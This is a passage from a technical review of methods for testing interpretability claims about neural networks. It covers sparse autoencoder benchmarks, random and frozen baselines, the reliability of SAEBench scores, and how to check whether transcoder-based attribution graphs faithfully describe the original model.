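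Researchers can also test whether a map generalises. On the IOI task, Sutter and colleagues' non-linear map worked well on new inputs that used the same names as the training data, but its IIA was low when the names were different. The map had apparently learned about particular names rather than a general rule. A random split of the data is therefore too easy a test, and the test inputs need to differ from the training inputs in content.

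Generalisation doesn't rule out the subspace illusion. The MLP direction in GPT-2 small removed 46.7 per cent of the logit difference on names and a template that DAS wasn't trained on. The disconnected part of that direction varies with the order of the names, so the direction also works on new sentences. Testing on new names can reveal that a map has memorised its training data, but only the whole-activation and unread-part checks test for a dormant pathway.

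Training the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network gives a useful baseline. If a map scores 95 per cent on the trained network and 90 per cent on the untrained one, most of its success doesn't depend on anything the network has learned. Sutter and colleagues compare the problem to an older debate about whether powerful probes could memorise a property instead of reading it from the activation. Researchers proposed several ways to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity but never settled on one, and Sutter and colleagues don't offer a rule for maps either.

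A high IIA also doesn't rule out other algorithms. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows that more than one algorithm can align with the same network. This can happen on a limited set of inputs, as in the addition example, where S = *a* + *b* and S = *b* + *c* both predicted 12.

### Learned directions, sparse features and single neurons

Researchers can look for a variable in single neurons, in the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), or in directions learned with DAS. Two benchmarks use interventions to compare such methods.

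*RAVEL* (2024) tests whether a method can isolate one attribute of an entity from the others. Suppose a model represents Paris as a city in France where people speak French. A method that has isolated the country should let us change it without changing the language. The benchmark therefore measures both whether the intended change occurs and whether the other attributes stay the same. It compares five families of methods on Llama2-7B, and a version of DAS trained on several objectives at once did best.

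In MIB's variable track, each entry specifies a location in the model and a way of dividing the activation there into features. The benchmark intervenes on the features that supposedly represent the variable and checks whether the output changes as it should under the proposed algorithm. Mueller and colleagues found that DAS performed best and that SAE features did no better than single neurons.

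DAS has an advantage in both comparisons because it learns from examples of the intended output changes, while an SAE learns to reconstruct activations with no information about which variable the researcher will look for. The success of DAS therefore shows that suitable directions exist, but not that researchers could have found them without knowing the variable in advance. The comparison between SAE features and neurons is more informative, since neither is trained for that variable. SAEs are supposed to separate concepts that single neurons mix together, but on this benchmark their features did no better than neurons.

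Arad and colleagues report that methods using non-linear functions during training substantially improved results in the 2025 competition based on the benchmark. These methods may have found variables that the models encode non-linearly. But Sutter and colleagues obtained perfect scores with non-linear maps on models that had learned nothing, so we can't conclude from a higher score alone that a method has found a variable the model uses. Running the winning methods on untrained copies of the same models would help to determine whether they had found such variables.

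## Testing sparse features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) divides a layer's activations into thousands of features. The researcher then looks for features that make sense, so they don't have to name a variable in advance. But nobody knows which features a language model really has, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect tests. An SAE can do well on several of these tests even when part of it is random.

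### How a sparse autoencoder learns

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation **x** into a longer list of numbers **z**, most of which are zero. The decoder multiplies each number by its own direction and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, **x̂**:

**z** = *f*(W_enc **x** + **b**_enc)

**x̂** = W_dec **z** + **b**_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the encoder supplies the rule for when that feature is active. The function *f* sets negative numbers to zero, and the vectors **b** are learned constants. In the traditional design, training minimises this loss:

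Loss = E[‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σ|*z*ᵢ|]

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises feature activity, which keeps most features at zero, and λ sets the balance between them. Newer designs limit activity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* largest feature values for each activation, while BatchTopK keeps the largest across a whole batch. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. Matryoshka SAEs contain smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones, each of which must reconstruct the activation on its own.

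Training usually starts from random directions. A recipe on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, for example, initializes the decoder with random columns and copies them into the encoder.

A low loss doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the features the model uses. Suppose a model represents two separate quantities along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the current activation is (3, 4). An SAE with these two directions reconstructs it as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), with a penalty of 7λ. An SAE with the single direction (0.6, 0.8) reconstructs it as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), with a penalty of 5λ. Both reconstructions are exact, so the loss is lower for the second SAE, even though the model doesn't use its direction. Over a whole dataset, the single direction gives a lower loss only if the two quantities often occur together in about this ratio.

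### What the usual tests can show

Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs activations:

Explained variance = 1 − E‖**x** − **x̂**‖² / E‖**x** − E[**x**]‖²

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation. Both SAEs in the example would score 1 on activations like (3, 4), so we can't use the score to determine which of them has the model's features. *stefanhex's shortform* informally compared SAEs with simple clustering and concluded that the result was evidence neither for nor against SAEs.

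Another test substitutes the reconstruction for the real activation while the language model runs, and measures how much worse the model predicts text:

Loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_model) / (L_zero − L_model)

L_zero is the model's loss when zeros replace the activation. If the losses are 2.0 for the intact model, 2.2 with the reconstruction and 12.0 with zeros, the SAE recovers 98 per cent. This shows that the reconstruction as a whole keeps most of what later layers use, but not that any one feature matches something the model uses. Zeros can also raise the loss so much that even a mediocre reconstruction scores well, so the raw increase of 0.2 is worth reporting too.

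Sparse probing checks whether a few features are enough to recognise a concept, such as a text's language. Researchers pick the features whose average activity differs most between texts with and without the concept, then train a probe on those features alone. Like any probe, this one shows only that the information is present. In a dictionary of tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

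Causal editing intervenes on the model. In the RAVEL benchmark, researchers copy selected feature values from the model's representation of one city into its representation of another. The score averages how often the edit changes the target attribute and how often it preserves the others. An edit that changes nothing would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second, so an average near 0.5 may mean that the edit had no effect. Researchers also use training to choose which features to copy, so a good score shows that some combination works, but not that each feature stands for one concept.

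Several of these tests use only half of the SAE. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, demonstrated this with an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. He shuffled the decoder so that each feature kept its activity but got another feature's direction. He also built an SAE with random weights and a similar number of active features. The table includes the automated interpretability score, which measures how well a written description predicts when a feature is active:

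| Test | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five features | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, five features | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

The sae-probes test is a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of 5. Shuffling made no real difference to either probing test or to interpretability, so none of the three measures can support a claim about a feature's direction. The random SAE's results also show that an accuracy of 0.5 is the wrong baseline for probing, because an SAE that has learned nothing scores close to 0.75.

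### Known features in synthetic data

Researchers can generate artificial activations from features they choose, so they know which features an SAE should find. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them with random strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 features and about 20 active at a time, to match the data. For each true feature, they found the learned direction with the highest cosine similarity to it, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

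In the easier setting, where all true features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned direction. With so many directions in only 100 dimensions, an SAE can apparently approximate an activation by combining directions that match none of the true features.

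In the harder setting, some features were active on 6 per cent of samples and others on only a few in a million. All four kinds of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, mainly the most common ones. The most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all feature activity, so an SAE can miss the rest and still reconstruct activations fairly well.

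Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that their features occur independently, unlike those of a real model, but argue that more realistic data would only be harder. They also tried SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset with correlated features. TopK again recovered features best, with an average cosine similarity of 0.64 or 0.83 depending on the number of active features, compared with 0.31 to 0.50 for the other three.

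Those other designs don't always recover features poorly, though. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five kinds, including BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, using the settings SynthSAEBench recommends. When he paired learned directions with true ones, the average cosine similarity was between 0.56 and 0.79 for nearly all the SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues used a different measure, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Both still show that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the true features.

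### Trained features against frozen ones

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE performs when it can't learn part of what it is supposed to learn. They trained SAEs on 500 million tokens of web text, with 73,728 features for Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 for Llama-3-8B. They compared each ordinary SAE with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** The directions stay at their random starting values, but the encoder learns when to activate them.
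- **Frozen encoder:** The encoder's weights stay random, and training changes only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- **Nearly frozen decoder:** Each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random start must stay at or above 0.8.

The headline results put the restricted versions close to ordinary SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But the probing figure comes from the frozen decoder, and the editing figure comes from the nearly frozen one. These are the averages for BatchTopK in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, over three training runs:

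| Test | Ordinary SAE | Nearly frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Probing, one feature | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Probing, five features | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

No restricted version does well on everything. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing but is far behind on editing, and the nearly frozen decoder shows the opposite pattern. Korznikov and colleagues also drew the frozen decoder's random directions to match the overall spread of real activations, which helped it somewhat.

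The nearly frozen decoder scored 0.88 on interpretability. Some of its features had abstract descriptions, such as expressions about future events and deadlines. Only about 30 per cent of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7. These results come from a single run with 200 features per SAE, so small differences between scores mean little.

Across the two models, the ordinary SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With three runs per version, a gap that isn't significant may still be real. The editing comparisons in layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3-8B are especially hard to interpret because every SAE there, ordinary or restricted, scored between 0.48 and 0.53, about what an edit with no effect would score.

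### How much a nearly frozen direction can learn

The closest match on editing comes from the nearly frozen decoder, and "nearly frozen" may be a misleading name for it. Let **r** be a direction's random start and **u** any direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. Training can move the direction to:

**d** = 0.8**r** + 0.6**u**

This direction has length 1 and a cosine similarity of exactly 0.8 with **r**, so it satisfies the restriction. If **u** is a true feature of the model, the direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training can therefore move a direction much closer to a true feature without violating the restriction.

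Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any direction can match a given feature exactly under this restriction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. Their calculation doesn't rule out a similarity of 0.6, which may be enough for an edit to work.

They also tried tighter limits, which let us measure the effect of the remaining movement. All the versions below started from uniformly random directions. The frozen decoder therefore explains much less variance than it did above, 0.430 against 0.570, because its directions no longer match the spread of real activations:

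| Cosine similarity with random start | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fully frozen) | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| At least 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| At least 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| At least 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Even the small movement allowed by a limit of 0.95 raises the editing score from 0.562 to 0.681 and accounts for more than half of the total gain in explained variance. These results support the objection. The probing score barely changes with the limit, as we'd expect, because probing doesn't use the decoder.

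Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit because ordinary training also moves directions slowly. After 5 per cent of training, one JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of its directions were still close to their random starts. They suspect, but don't claim to have confirmed, that SAEs mainly learn to select useful combinations from a large random dictionary. If they are right, ordinary SAEs learn less than researchers assume. But the nearly frozen version would also resemble an ordinary SAE early in training, which would make it a poor stand-in for a random one.

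The fully frozen versions provide cleaner evidence, but they also learn something. A feature consists of a direction and a rule for when it is active, and the SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn the rule, so its good probing score is unsurprising. The frozen encoder is a fairer comparison for probing, and its gap is wider (0.638 against 0.721). Chanin's random SAE learned neither directions nor rules, and its editing score was only 0.291, against 0.697 for the original. This suggests that the frozen SAEs' editing scores depend on the part they can still learn, rather than on chance alone.

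The experiments show that an SAE can score highly without both halves having learned meaningful features. Ordinary SAEs may still have learned something meaningful, and Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of current tests rather than a verdict against SAEs.

### Sparse features in untrained models

Researchers can randomise the language model that the SAE is meant to explain, instead of restricting the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several random versions of each. One version had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. Another kept the trained token embeddings and randomised the rest, and a third used the weights from before training. As a control, they gave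 the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation.

In Pythia-6.9B, interpretability scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. Explained variance was broadly similar for trained and random models. Loss recovered was not useful for this comparison, because a random model predicts text badly whether or not the SAE's reconstructions replace its activations.

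An untrained model can produce interpretable features because it still gives each token a consistent vector. A feature that is active only on the word "hospital" is easy to describe, and an SAE may find one in a model that has learned nothing about hospitals. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already made up of sparse elements and that random layers preserve or perhaps strengthen this structure. Their experiments with small artificial networks partly support both ideas.

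To distinguish such features from more abstract ones, they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens:

Entropy = −Σ *p*ₜ log₂ *p*ₜ

Here *p*ₜ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token *t*. A feature active on one token has an entropy of 0, and one spread equally over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models, but in random models it was generally lower and didn't rise. The control also had high entropy, so a wide spread alone isn't a sign of abstraction. A wide spread is more informative when the feature also has a good interpretability score.

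Heap and colleagues cite contrary evidence from earlier work, in which interpretability scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one and SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. They suggest that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts needn't be rare.

According to a comment in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, other interpretability researchers accepted the results but thought the automated scoring method partly explained them. That would limit what the experiment shows about SAEs, but the score still wouldn't be evidence of learned features. An SAE may also describe a random model faithfully, since passing on the structure of the input is a simple form of computation, but the score wouldn't show that the model had learned the features.

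### How reliable the benchmark scores are

Many researchers use SAEBench, a software suite that includes sparse probing, sae-probes, automated interpretability and RAVEL, to compare SAEs. It also has two tests that remove features. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains probes for several classes, such as professions, and removes the features that matter most to one probe. The score is the damage to that probe minus the average damage to the others. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a probe on biased data, such as a set in which every doctor is a man, then removes the features associated with sex and measures how much of the bias disappears.

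Chanin first measured how much the scores vary when nothing about the SAE changes. He ran each test five times with different random seeds on one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, then calculated the smallest difference between two single-run scores that would be reliable at the 95 per cent level:

Smallest reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × *s* ≈ 3.93*s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation over the five runs, and 2.776 is the value from the *t*-distribution for a sample of five. For sae-probes with five features, the mean score was 0.800 and the smallest reliable difference was 0.008. For TPP with 50 features removed, the mean score was 0.094 and the smallest reliable difference was 0.083, almost as large as the mean.

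Suppose we compare two SAEs, A and B, with one run of each test:

| Test | A | B | Difference | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, five features | 0.806 | 0.795 | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.080 | 0.140 | 0.060 | 0.083 |

B's TPP score is 75 per cent higher than A's, but the gap could easily be noise. A's much smaller lead on sae-probes is reliable. Averaging three runs for each SAE would lower the TPP threshold to about 0.048 by Chanin's formula, so a gap of 0.060 would exceed it. (His paper prints a multiplier of 1.6 for three runs, but his formula gives 2.3.) These thresholds account only for randomness in the test, so A's lead might disappear if we trained A and B again from new random starts.

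A stable score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin compared the scores of his 35 synthetic SAEs with how well they had recovered the true features. Sparse probing generally ranked better SAEs higher. With 16 features per probe, the rank correlation between score and recovery was 0.49 for single features and 0.87 for combinations, where 1 is perfect agreement. But sparse probing couldn't separate good SAEs from very good ones, because nearly all of them scored above 0.99 on single features.

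TPP's correlation with true quality was −0.03 at its standard setting of 10 features. SCR's was 0.65 at its standard setting, but −0.64 with 500 features removed. Even at the standard setting, an SAE built from the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin couldn't check interpretability or RAVEL this way, because both need real text and a real language model.

Finally, he tested whether the benchmark could distinguish between SAEs. Its tests ranked four very different SAEs for Gemma-2-2B in broadly consistent order, with an average correlation of 0.44 between tests. For four similar Matryoshka SAEs, the average was 0.08, so which one looked best depended largely on the test. He trained each of these four from three random starts and found that only 7 of 34 measures clearly detected differences between the designs. Four of the seven concerned the SAE's basic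 operation, such as reconstruction error. The other three were sae-probes with one feature, sae-probes with five features, and RAVEL's combined score.

TPP and SCR scores also fell during training when the tests removed 500 features, which would mean an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin advises against using either test. He considers sae-probes the most reliable of the tests that go beyond reconstruction, although it can't show whether the model uses a feature.

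### An order of checks

1. **State which part of a feature the claim concerns.** A claim about when the feature is active concerns the encoder, and a claim about what it adds to the activation concerns the decoder. A claim that the model uses the feature needs an intervention.
2. **Measure reconstruction.** Report explained variance and the raw increase in the model's loss. If the SAE loses much of what the model needs, its features can't fully explain the model's behaviour.
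3. **Train the baselines.** Use a frozen encoder for claims about activity and a frozen decoder for claims about directions. For claims about what the model has learned, train the same kind of SAE on a randomised copy of the model. Keep the data and settings the same.
4. **Run sae-probes on all of them.** Judge the SAE by its lead over the baselines, since chance is too easy to beat.
5. **Intervene on the features in the claim.** Average scores for a whole dictionary can't establish what one feature does. Change that feature, and report the effect on the target behaviour separately from the effect on other behaviours.
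6. **Repeat before ranking SAEs.** Run the tests with new seeds and compare each gap with the smallest reliable difference for that SAE, then retrain the SAEs from new random starts and see whether the gap remains.

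## Testing replacement models and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation at one point in a model, but not how the next MLP transforms it. To follow a computation from layer to layer, researchers build a more readable copy of the model, called a replacement model. They then trace which of its features influenced which others on a single prompt, and draw the result as an attribution graph. The graph describes the copy, so they need separate tests to check whether it also describes the original.

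### From transcoders to replacement models

A transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts its output as a sum of a few learned directions. Each feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector, as in a sparse autoencoder, so we can calculate how strongly a feature in one layer drives a feature in a later layer without tracing the signal through thousands of neurons.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

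**a**ₗ = JumpReLU(W_enc **x**ₗ)

**ŷ**ₗ = sum over all layers *k* ≤ ℓ of W_dec(*k* → ℓ) **a**ₖ

Here **x**ₗ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, **a**ₗ holds the feature activations, and **ŷ**ₗ is the predicted MLP output. Training minimises the prediction error over all layers plus a penalty on feature activity. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of about 21.7 per cent.

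Replacing every MLP's output with the transcoder's prediction gives the full replacement model. Its errors accumulate from layer to layer, so a local replacement model is also built for each prompt. It keeps the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run, and adds back whatever each prediction missed. If an MLP outputs 4 and the transcoder predicts 3.5, the local replacement model adds an error term of 0.5.

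On that prompt, the local replacement model matches the original exactly, however bad the transcoder is. With a transcoder that always predicted 0, the error term would be 4 and the match would still be exact. On a different input, the error term would still be 4, and the two models would no longer match.

Even a transcoder that needs no error term may compute its output differently from the MLP. Suppose an MLP computes ReLU(*a*) + ReLU(*b*), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and *a* and *b* are equal throughout the training data. A transcoder with the single feature 2 × ReLU(*a*) predicts every output in that data correctly. It uses one active feature instead of two, so the penalty on activity favours it. When *a* and *b* are both 2, the MLP and the transcoder both output 4. If we raise *a* to 3 and leave *b* at 2, the MLP outputs 5 and the transcoder outputs 6.

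The cross-layer design adds the risk of hiding interactions between features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with per-layer transcoders contains a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaces this chain with features in layer 1 that write to all the later layers. The graph becomes easier to read, but it can't show the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other across layers, as the per-layer graph does. If these features also reinforce each other in the original model, the simpler graph misdescribes it.

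### How an attribution graph is computed

The nodes of an attribution graph are the active features at each token position, the token embeddings, the error terms and the logits of likely next tokens. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target *t* has the weight:

A(*s* → *t*) = *a*ₛ × *w*(*s* → *t*)

Here *a*ₛ is the activation of the source, and *w* is how much each unit of that activation adds to the target's input. The signal may travel directly along the residual stream or through attention heads. The local replacement model fixes the attention weights and the normalisation factors, so the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input. For example, a feature might receive 3 from an earlier feature (an activation of 2 times a weight of 1.5), 2 from a token embedding and −1 from an error term. Its input is 4, so it is active if its threshold is below 4.

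One backward pass through the model gives all the edges into one node. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent.

In one example, the 18-layer model is given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". According to the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for outputting that word's first letter in the right position, and these activate a feature for outputting "DAG".

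We could test this account by suppressing the "Digital" features in the local replacement model. As long as no feature crossed its threshold, every change would match the graph, because the graph's edges are that model's connections. The test would check whether we calculated the graph correctly, but it couldn't reveal a difference between the local replacement model and the original model.

The graph also takes the attention weights as given, so it shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", but omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which is the central step in induction. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph also omits how the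 model recognised the correct option. A graph could therefore leave out the most important step in a computation even if all its edges were accurate.

### Do the outputs agree?

The simplest check is to run the full replacement model, without error terms, and compare its output with the original's. With the largest cross-layer transcoder, the replacement for the 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50 per cent of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

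A top-1 match test, which checks whether the replacement model and the original have the same most likely token, can be too strict or too lenient. If the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.41 and 0.39 and the replacement model reverses them, the test counts this as a failure. If the original gives a token 0.79 and the replacement model gives it 0.30, the test counts this as a success as long as no other token is more likely. KL divergence would be small in the first case and large in the second.

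In image generation, Mazur and colleagues replaced 32 MLPs in FLUX.1[schnell] with transcoders at all four denoising steps. They compared the final latents, the compressed arrays that a decoder turns into images, with those of the original model. The average cosine similarity over 512 prompts was 0.78, which measures how well the transcoders work without error terms. When they used the local replacement model, which includes error terms, at one step and the original model at the others, the similarity was between 0.985 and 1.000. These higher figures mainly confirm that the software adds the error terms correctly.

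### Good reconstruction and good replacement

A transcoder with a lower reconstruction error can make a worse replacement. Suppose an MLP outputs (10, 1), but later layers use only the second number. The prediction (10, 0) has a squared error of 1, about 1 per cent of the output's squared length, but it gets the second number wrong. The prediction (5, 1) is a better replacement because it gets that number right, even though its squared error is about 25 per cent.

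*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found this kind of gap in real models. It compared transcoders with sparsified MLPs, which use the model's own neurons. For each token, a sparsified MLP keeps only the 50 or so most active neurons and sets the rest to zero. A trained linear map then adjusts the output.

On Gemma 3 4B, the sparsified MLPs had a lower KL divergence from the original model than transcoders did, but a substantially higher reconstruction error. The advantage on KL divergence also appeared in other models. Without the trained map, the sparsified MLPs did badly on both measures. Adding more trained terms reduced reconstruction error but not KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour.

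The comparison isn't entirely even, because the linear map was trained partly to reduce KL divergence, while standard transcoder training rewards only reconstruction and sparsity. Transcoders trained with a similar adjustment might do better. The result still shows that measuring reconstruction error can't replace testing the output.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared the Jacobians of transcoders and MLPs. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how fast each output changes with each input. In the earlier example, when *a* and *b* are both 2, the MLP's Jacobian is (1, 1) and the transcoder's is (2, 0). Their cosine similarity is 0.71, which reveals an error that reconstruction misses because the outputs are identical.

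In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was only about 0.3. Nearly all of it came from what Shabalin and Piotrowski call neuron features, whose encoder and decoder both closely match a single neuron. The similarity was also about 0.3 with these features alone, and about 0.05 with all the others together. Across 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features made up roughly half of the active features in late layers.

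The remaining features may still be useful. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that respond to particular two-word phrases. In 75.6 per cent of cases, the example that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the right phrase. For neurons, this almost never happened. But a feature that detects a phrase need not correspond to anything the model computes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far these features do. The Jacobian covers only small changes to one layer, so we can't use it to determine what happens when we suppress a feature completely.

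A larger change was tested on addition in Llama-3.1-8B, where earlier researchers had traced the calculation to 28 neurons in one layer. Removing the contributions of the matching neuron features reduced accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent. Other features that wrote to the same part of the activation space had no strong effect.

Their evidence on cross-layer transcoders is preliminary. In one transcoder for Gemma 2 2B and another for Llama 3.2 1B, features that relied more on cross-layer connections resembled individual neurons less. They take this as a sign that these connections don't follow the original computation. But a feature that summarizes computation across several layers needn't resemble any single neuron, so the resemblance is weak evidence either way.

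### How much influence passes through features

Error terms tell us nothing about how the model arrived at a value, so a graph in which most of the influence comes from them explains little. To measure this, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and rescale them so that the edges into each node sum to 1. They collect these in a matrix A and add up paths of every length:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

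Each entry of B is the total influence of one node on another. Suppose a logit gets 75 per cent of its input from a feature and 25 per cent from an error term, and the feature gets 80 per cent from a token embedding and 20 per cent from another error term. The token's influence on the logit is then 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60. The other 0.40 comes from error terms, so the graph's replacement score is 0.60.

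The completeness score is less strict because it evaluates each node separately. It averages the share of each node's input that comes from features and tokens, weighted by the node's influence on the output. Here that gives (1 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.80) / 1.75, or about 0.77.

On one example prompt, a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. Per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features scored 0.37 and 0.78. Although the completeness scores are similar, we can trace much more of the output back to the prompt with the cross-layer transcoder.

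Pruning lowers the scores, because the removed nodes count as errors. On another acronym prompt, the completeness score was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes, 0.70 for the 55-node graph left by the default pruning, and 0.58 for a graph with 27 nodes. Researchers should therefore report the score of the graph they present. Ameisen and colleagues did not score their simplified diagrams, which leave out features they considered necessary but uninteresting.

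A low score is a useful warning that a graph may not explain the model's behaviour. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request that contained scrambled capitals and misspelt words. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

A high score is weak evidence about how the original model works. The transcoder that computes 2 × ReLU(*a*) has no errors on its training data, so it adds no error to the graph even though it gets the mechanism wrong. The score can also rank replacement models differently than the check on outputs does. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that one family of transcoders had higher replacement scores than sparsified MLPs when 10 to 100 features were active per token, even though the sparsified MLPs had lower KL divergence.

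### Perturbing the original model

To test whether an attribution graph accurately describes the original model, we have to change a feature in that model and compare the effects with the graph's predictions. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* can compute a graph, set its features to chosen values and show how the model's output changes.

Ameisen and colleagues usually reverse a feature by setting its activation to the negative of its normal value. They insert the changed contribution over a range of layers, then run the remaining layers with attention weights fixed at their original values. In the acronym example, reversing a word's features weakened the features for its first letter. Reversing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the features for saying "DA", as expected from the graph.

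An addition problem gave a more mixed result. For 36 + 59, the attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the model's answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit didn't change, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had added 9 to itself. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports separate pathways but not a precise account of what the last-digit pathway does when disturbed.

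Individual examples may be unusually favourable, so Ameisen and colleagues also compared many predicted effects with the actual ones. They ablated one feature at a time and measured the change in later features. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's influence scores. Influence scores also predicted a feature's effect on the output better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did.

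A harder test compares the whole pattern of changes in the local replacement model with that in the original model. One layer after the perturbation, the two patterns had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If the error is relative to the squared size of the real change, a predicted change of the right size with this cosine similarity would have an error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. Most of the mismatch at this layer therefore seems to be in the direction of the change rather than its size.

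The mismatch grows with each further layer. The direction gradually becomes less accurate, while the size can become very inaccurate, especially for transcoders with more features. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalisation factors are the cause, because the original model rescales its activations at every layer and the local replacement model can't adjust its scaling. A long chain of features in a graph is therefore less trustworthy than a single step, even when each feature has a convincing description.

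The case studies also used fairly lenient tests. They usually changed groups of features together, checked only whether effects went in the right direction, and reported the layer range with the largest effect. Fixing attention also favors the graph, because a perturbation could otherwise change where later heads attend.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

The best-known test of this kind comes from the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and answered "Austin". The graph suggested that the model took two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

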